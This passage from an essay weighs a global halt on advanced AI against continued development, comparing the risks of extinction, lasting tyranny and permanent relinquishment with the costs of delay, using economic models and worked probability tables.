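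80,000 Hours reports that "a highly simplified calculation" puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%. Althaus says Clare estimated the chance that a totalitarian regime would control the world indefinitely at about 1 in 30,000. Althaus gives a considerably higher figure for a broader risk, that a totalitarian regime controls a significant part of humanity's future, but adds that he has not thought much about it.

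Clare's figure depends on the assumption that a regime in control of the world would have only a 1% chance of lasting forever, so it implies about a 0.3% chance that such a regime would arise. The argument about lock-in is a reason to think the 1% is too low. If AGI gave the regime an even chance of lasting forever, the combined probability would rise to 0.15%, or about 1 in 670. Caplan's estimate of 5% for a world tyranny within a thousand years is much higher still, even though he made it before most people thought AGI was near.

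Little research supports these numbers. Hadshar announced the article on power concentration in *New 80k problem profile*, calling it "one of the only write-ups" on the overall risk. She knew of only a few dozen people working to reduce that risk. 80,000 Hours knew of nobody working solely on stable totalitarianism. None of the estimates shows how a halt would change the risk.

A fair comparison would also have to include what happens after the halt. Suppose that the regime itself has a probability *r* of becoming a lasting tyranny. Let *u* be the probability that unrestricted development would lead to one now, and *v* the probability that development would lead to one after the halt. The halt reduces the total risk if

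*r* + (1 − *r*)*v* < *u*.

If *u* is 10% and the halt gives governments time to reduce the later risk to 5%, the halt helps as long as *r* is below about 5.3%. If the world resumes development with no better safeguards than before, *v* equals *u*, and any risk from the regime raises the total risk. Hadshar does not include a halt in her list of safeguards, but she suggests some that governments could develop during one, such as checking AI models for secret loyalties, training them to follow the law and giving legislatures access to the best systems.

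Scher and colleagues envisage a globally monitored project after a halt. That project might build the first superintelligence, so its members would have to decide who controlled it. Forethought would give control to a coalition of democracies with fixed voting shares. It would also make the arrangement temporary, as the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat did, requiring members to renegotiate it after a set number of years. But a board that controlled a superintelligence might refuse to give it up when that period ended.

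Forethought prefers a project run by democracies, partly because of a survey in 24 countries. In the countries most likely to join, 31% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 64% across the whole survey. But a global halt would need China's consent, and Chinese leaders would be unlikely to give it if a coalition of democracies were to control the project that followed.

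## How the possible losses compare

To weigh a halt against the alternative, people need to measure extinction, stable dystopia, permanent relinquishment and delay in the same unit. Lives are the obvious unit, but the comparison then depends heavily on whether people who may never be born count.

### People alive today

If AI killed everyone, about 8.2 billion people would die, so each percentage point of extinction risk adds 82 million expected deaths. About 62 million people die in an ordinary year. Even if advanced AI would have prevented all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would on average prevent more deaths than it caused if the delay lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.76 percentage points (62/82).

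In the LessWrong discussion of Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), Matthew Barnett, who wants AI development to go faster, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, both thought a one-year pause would have to reduce the risk from AI by about 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile. They disagreed about how much a pause would help. Kokotajlo guessed that one around the arrival of AGI would reduce the risk by ten points or more. Barnett doubted that any measure could achieve so much, because he put the whole risk at not much more than 10%.

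Barnett (2026) writes in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* that he would accept a one-year delay to cut the risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay to cut it by one. He says that nearly a billion people would die of disease and ageing in those ten years. At the present rate, about 620 million people would die from all causes, but he is right that this is far more than 82 million, which is one percent of the world's population.

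AI would not prevent every death, especially in its first years. If it would have prevented a third of deaths, a year's delay would lead to about 21 million more of them, and the cut in extinction risk needed to justify the delay would fall to a quarter of a percentage point. The required cut would be smaller still if the people AI saved gained only ten years each, because extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. But if everyone who survived could expect to live for centuries, each death would be about the same loss, and the required cut would return to a quarter of a point.

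Whether a bad outcome is permanent makes little difference to people alive today. A tyranny that fell after a century would be almost as bad for them as one that never fell, and a permanent ban on advanced AI would be no worse for them than a ban that outlasted them.

### Everyone who might ever live

Permanence matters far more to anyone who also counts future people. In his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom suggests that if humanity settled other star systems, the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, could contain 10<sup>23</sup> humans. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) quotes this figure. Every year of delay therefore wastes an enormous number of possible lives. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that developing technology as fast as possible should not be the priority.

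If a civilisation in space could last a billion years, a one-year delay would reduce its value by about a billionth. One percentage point of extinction risk would reduce its expected value by a hundredth, as much as a delay of ten million years. Bostrom's essay gives about the same figure. A fifty-year halt would therefore be worthwhile if it cut the risk by even 0.00001 of a percentage point. By this reasoning, the deaths that dominate Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing hardly matter.

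The same reasoning also makes some futures without extinction nearly as bad as extinction. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord counts an unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, even though people survive it. He distinguishes between dystopias that nobody wants but nobody can change, those that a few people enforce on everyone else, and those that most people want because they do not see what they are missing. A permanent tyranny would be an enforced dystopia. A permanent ban on advanced AI could be one that people want, and Ord gives a world that gives up all further technological progress as an example of that kind.

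Ord judges a dystopia by what remains possible after it ends. In the passages that 80,000 Hours quotes, he says that a dystopia can be an existential catastrophe without lasting millions of years, if humanity is much more likely to collapse or die out afterwards than to recover. If it leaves humanity's chances intact, he calls it a dark age. Caplan's thousand-year tyranny could be either. If it were a dark age, humanity would lose a millionth of a billion-year future, which makes the tyranny less important than a thousandth of a percentage point of extinction risk. Anyone who finds that result appalling has a reason to count the victims' suffering separately.

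A permanent ban is nearly as bad as extinction only if it also keeps humanity on Earth. Ten billion people on one planet are about one ten-trillionth of 10<sup>23</sup>. But people might learn to settle other star systems without superintelligence, even if it took thousands of years longer. The ban would then cause only a delay, and by Bostrom's argument, a delay of that length is trivial.

Tyranny could also be worse than extinction, because its victims would be alive to suffer. Rudi C, a commenter on Tabarrok's post, preferred extinction to a stagnant totalitarian state, and thought that people pushing for totalitarianism had never lived under it. Wei Dai replied that he had arguably lived under it himself, and that he supported a pause partly because AGI would make totalitarianism more likely. Survivors of real tyrannies have mostly wanted to go on living, which is some evidence against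 Rudi C's ranking. But they could hope that the regime would end, unlike people in a stable dystopia.

### Is the future really that large?

Bostrom's argument depends on humanity surviving for a very long time after it escapes the present danger. Jebari and Adler point out that this is far from certain. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe at one in six this century. If the risk stayed that high, the chance of a catastrophe within a thousand years would be 1 − (5/6)<sup>10</sup>, or 84%. Preventing extinction now would still be very valuable, but it would give humanity only about six more centuries on average.

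Jebari and Adler expect extinction risk to fall because they think states will eventually form a world system of governance. Such a system would make wars and arms races between great powers less likely and help states cooperate against pandemics. By this argument, a global AI regime might be valuable as a step towards wider cooperation. But Jebari and Adler say a voluntary union of states and a centralised world state would reduce extinction risk in similar ways. The two would carry very different risks of tyranny, so anyone who uses their argument to support a regime still has to say which they want.

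Barnett objects that Bostrom's reasoning fits an asteroid better than AI. An asteroid could leave the Earth without any intelligent life, but an AI that killed humanity would probably survive and might settle the galaxy. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement and counts the loss as the eight billion people who would die. The objection works only if the AI's future would be worth having. One reader doubted that a system ruthless enough to kill everyone would create much that he valued. Barnett thinks it is a mistake to assume that machines cannot have morally valuable lives. He may be right, but that is no reason to expect that the machines that replaced humanity would have such lives.

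He also thinks that nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years. This equally weakens the case for a halt and the fear that a halt would keep humanity from ever settling other star systems.

Shulman and Thornley make a more practical objection. If future people count for so much, governments should reduce existential risk even if their own citizens must make extreme sacrifices, and no democracy could adopt such a policy. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

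### What economists would risk for growth

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, examined how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption by a rate *g* each year but carries a yearly risk *δ* of killing everyone. People can run it for as long as they like and then switch it off. They should stop when

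*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*,

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so *v* is now about 6. If *g* is 10% and *δ* is 1%, they should run the AI until *v* reaches 10.

How long that takes depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure by *γ*. When *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. People should then run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. When *γ* is 2, extra wealth soon adds very little, so they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never switch the AI on, since *g*/*δ* is then only 5.

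Jones also considers a single, permanent decision to adopt AI, where all the risk comes at the start. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| *γ* | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The figure of 7.1% for unlimited wealth looks surprisingly low. When *γ* is 2, Jones's formula for wellbeing is 7 − 1/*c*, with today's consumption set at 1. Wellbeing is therefore 6 today and can never exceed 7. If the economy would otherwise not grow, people should accept a risk of at most one in seven, or 14%, to get from 6 to 7. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring half of that gain anyway, which lowers the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

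The value of longer lives has no such ceiling. Halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29% when *γ* is 2, so the economic case for taking large risks depends mostly on medicine. If people give more weight to the distant future, the acceptable risk for unlimited wealth alone falls towards zero, because more is at stake, but with the medical gains included it rises above 90%. It rises because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower death rates make the population grow faster forever. In another version, where the number of births stays constant and lives become twice as long, the limit is 50%.

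According to Jones, people with less money should accept more risk because extra consumption is worth more to them. But his formula gives absurd results for the very poor. When *γ* is 2, wellbeing falls to zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. The formula therefore treats the lives of the many people who consume less than that as worse than death.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask a similar question about AI that raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. With a discount rate of 3%, they find that the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 45% when *γ* is 1, but only 0.28% when it is 1.5. (Their text gives 0.0028%, but their table implies 0.28%.) When *γ* is 2, the limit is about 0.001%, thousands of times lower than Jones's. The difference comes mainly from how good they assume life is today. Their results imply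 that people now consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be no better than death. If so, people already have almost everything that wealth can give them, and hardly any risk is worth taking for more.

Growiec and Prettner prefer values of *γ* above 1, which fit most studies of how people behave. They also show how much discounting can understate future losses. When *γ* is 1, a planner with their 3% discount rate would accept the certain extinction of humanity as long as it came at least 42 years after AI took over.

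In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that AI development goes ahead. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. He finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most cases, and that the average justified spending across his simulations is above 8%, even if future generations are given no weight. This supports Shulman and Thornley. Furman's model implies that the end of the data-centre boom would reduce growth by about half a percentage point in the first year. That loss would fit within such a budget, but the later loss of growth from forgoing better AI might exceed it.

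### How long humanity should wait

Jones leaves out the possibility of waiting until AI is safer. Damon Binder's 2021 model, which includes it, gives a simple rule for humanity as a whole. Let *p* be the chance that launching superintelligence now would end in catastrophe, *r* the rate at which safety research reduces that chance, and *m* the yearly chance that some other disaster destroys humanity first. A little more waiting improves the chance of a safe launch in proportion to *rp*, and loses humanity's future in proportion to *m*(1 − *p*). Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

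*p* > *m*/(*m* + *r*).

If the launch risk falls by 10% a year and the other dangers come to 0.1% a year, humanity should wait until the launch risk is below about 1%. Starting from 10%, that would take 22 years. On the same assumptions about safety research, Bostrom's formula with the real death rate gives a wait of about five years for people who care only about their own lifespans.

*m* should also include the regime's dangers. Suppose that each year of a halt adds a 0.2% chance of a permanent tyranny as bad as extinction. Then *m* is 0.3%, and humanity should launch when the risk falls to 2.8%, after about 12 years instead of 22. So even a small yearly risk of tyranny is a strong argument against a very long halt, though a much weaker one against a short halt.

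Nobody knows how fast safety research would reduce the danger. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, starts from the AI Futures Project's example of a 75% risk of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. Gan asks whether a regulator could cap the monthly risk at about 1% and still delay AI by no more than a year. In one plan, the developer first puts all its computing power into safety research and then resumes development. The risk of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI over five years. But if safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could meet both limits.

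*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) puts the chance of catastrophe at 80% in a race and 6.7% with a two-year pause that everyone respects. These figures assume that the most dangerous period of development would last 18 months at full speed. If it would last 36 months, the same pause leaves a 26% risk.

Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) is less favourable to pauses. It assumes that a six-month pause would cut AI's yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most cases the pause does slightly more harm than good, because it delays growth and makes AI only a little safer. This is a reasonable objection to a pause that achieves so little, but not to one that achieves what Gan's plan does.

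### A worked comparison

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that without a regime, the chance of extinction is 10% and the chance of a lasting tyranny is 3%. With a regime, the chance of extinction falls to 4%, but tyranny rises to 6% and there is a 2% chance of permanent relinquishment. If all three outcomes are equally bad, the regime is slightly better, with an expected loss of 12 points (4 + 6 + 2) compared with 13 without it (10 + 3).

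Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the others as they were.

| Assumption | Loss without a regime | Loss with a regime | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three outcomes are equally bad | 13 | 12 | Regime |
| The regime's risk of tyranny is 8% | 13 | 14 | No regime |
| Tyranny is half as bad as extinction | 11.5 | 9 | Regime |
| Tyranny is twice as bad as extinction | 16 | 18 | No regime |
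| The extinction risks are half as large (5% and 2%) | 8 | 10 | No regime |
| The regime also delays AI by ten years, and only existing people count | 13 | 15.5 | No regime |

The last row assumes that AI would have prevented about 290 million of the 620 million deaths in those ten years, a bit under half. Counting only people alive today, that is equivalent to 3.5 percentage points of extinction risk. If all future people count, a ten-year delay adds almost nothing to the regime's losses, and the regime still comes out slightly better.

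If relinquishment is as bad as extinction, the regime is the better choice as long as tyranny is less than about 1.3 times as bad as extinction. If the regime's risk of tyranny is 8%, that limit falls to 0.8 times. So someone who thinks life under tyranny would still be worth something might support even a fairly dangerous regime, while someone who agrees with Rudi C should oppose even a fairly safe one.

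Estimates of extinction risk matter even more. If the risk without a regime were 90%, as MIRI's researchers believe, and the regime removed the same proportion of it, the expected loss would be 44 points with the regime and 93 without it. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, suggested in the discussion of Tabarrok's post that people who put the risk at 10% might stop being allies of those who put it above 80%. He thinks the regulation favoured by the second group has a significant chance of leading to catastrophe, through totalitarianism or through governments that are worse at alignment than companies.

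### Guesses and rights

These probabilities are all guesses, and a one-point lead means nothing when each number could be wrong by five. But people who refuse to give numbers still have to choose, and they rely on the same guesses without stating them. The calculation is more useful for finding which guesses matter. In the example, settling whether relinquishment has a 1% or 3% chance could at most produce a tie, while halving the extinction risk reverses the result.

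Ngo draws a different lesson from this uncertainty. Quoting the researcher Scott Garrabrant, he says that people who think everything is doomed should try not to mess anything up, because humanity's best hope is that they are wrong. Kokotajlo answers that doctors operate on patients who would probably die otherwise, even though operations often go badly. His reply is convincing if humanity is probably doomed without intervention, but Ngo doubts that it is.

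A deeper objection is that benefits to others do not cancel a violation of someone's rights. If an inspectorate imprisons an innocent researcher, it wrongs that person even if the regime saves a million others. Barnett prefers a presumption of liberty because a cautious society has to coerce people who want to innovate. He doubts that humanity would have been better off if Britain had industrialised much more slowly.

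However, a developer who exposes everyone to a 10% risk of death without their permission also threatens their rights. Most people who value liberty accept that nobody is free to store explosives in a block of flats. Rights therefore do not settle whether there should be a regime, but they limit what a regime may do. It could close a dangerous laboratory, for example, but it should not punish the researchers' families, even if that would deter others.

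Barnett also thinks that people may care more about those they love. In the 2024 discussion he wrote that he had no strong urge to sacrifice everyone he knew to slightly improve humanity's chance of survival. Someone with a dying mother might reasonably oppose a halt for her sake, but a government is also responsible to later generations.

### Which choice could people undo?

When people are unsure, a choice they can reverse deserves extra weight because they may learn something later. Economists call the study of such choices real options theory. Tan notes in *The Suicide Region* that the theory predicts investors will delay when they face extreme uncertainty. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who find that adopting a transformative technology later can be best if some of its harms are irreversible.

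Suppose a successful launch is worth 100, a failed one is worth −1,000, and the chance of failure is 10%. Launching now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000, or −10, so it would be better never to launch. Now suppose ten years of research would reveal whether the system was safe, but the delay would reduce the value of success to 80. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 80, or 72, because people would launch only if the system proved safe. If there is a 30% chance that the halt never ends, waiting is still worth about 50. If the research would reveal nothing and make the launch no safer, waiting is worth 0.

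The extra value of waiting therefore comes from learning something and being able to act on it. A halt would lose part of this value if it deprived safety researchers of the systems they needed to study, and all of it if nobody could lift the halt.

A failed launch of superintelligence is the least reversible event in the comparison. Continuing to develop AI for another year is only partly reversible. Governments could still stop the next year, but they cannot recall a published method or every copy of a model, and they do not know which year will be the last in which stopping is possible. If one country waits alone, its rival may also make the decision for both. Tan observes that the United States and China are accelerating, contrary to what the theory predicts.

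In principle, a halt is easier to undo, because governments can repeal a treaty. But they cannot bring back people who died waiting for a cure, and during the halt humanity would remain exposed to other dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that stopping technological progress is not safe once any risky technology exists, because further progress can produce solutions and makes people rich enough to pay for more safety. They find that risk is typically lowest when technological growth is above zero. A halt on general AI would not stop all growth, but it would slow some research that might protect people from pandemics.

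The reversibility of a halt also depends on how governments enforce it. If members keep their chips and can leave after a year's notice, they can correct a mistake fairly easily, but a government that merely wants to restart the race can leave just as easily. MIRI's draft would make departing members give up their large chip clusters, which protects better against extinction but makes an unnecessary halt harder to end. Supporters of a halt therefore cannot claim the full benefit of reversibility while also proposing enforcement that no member could escape.
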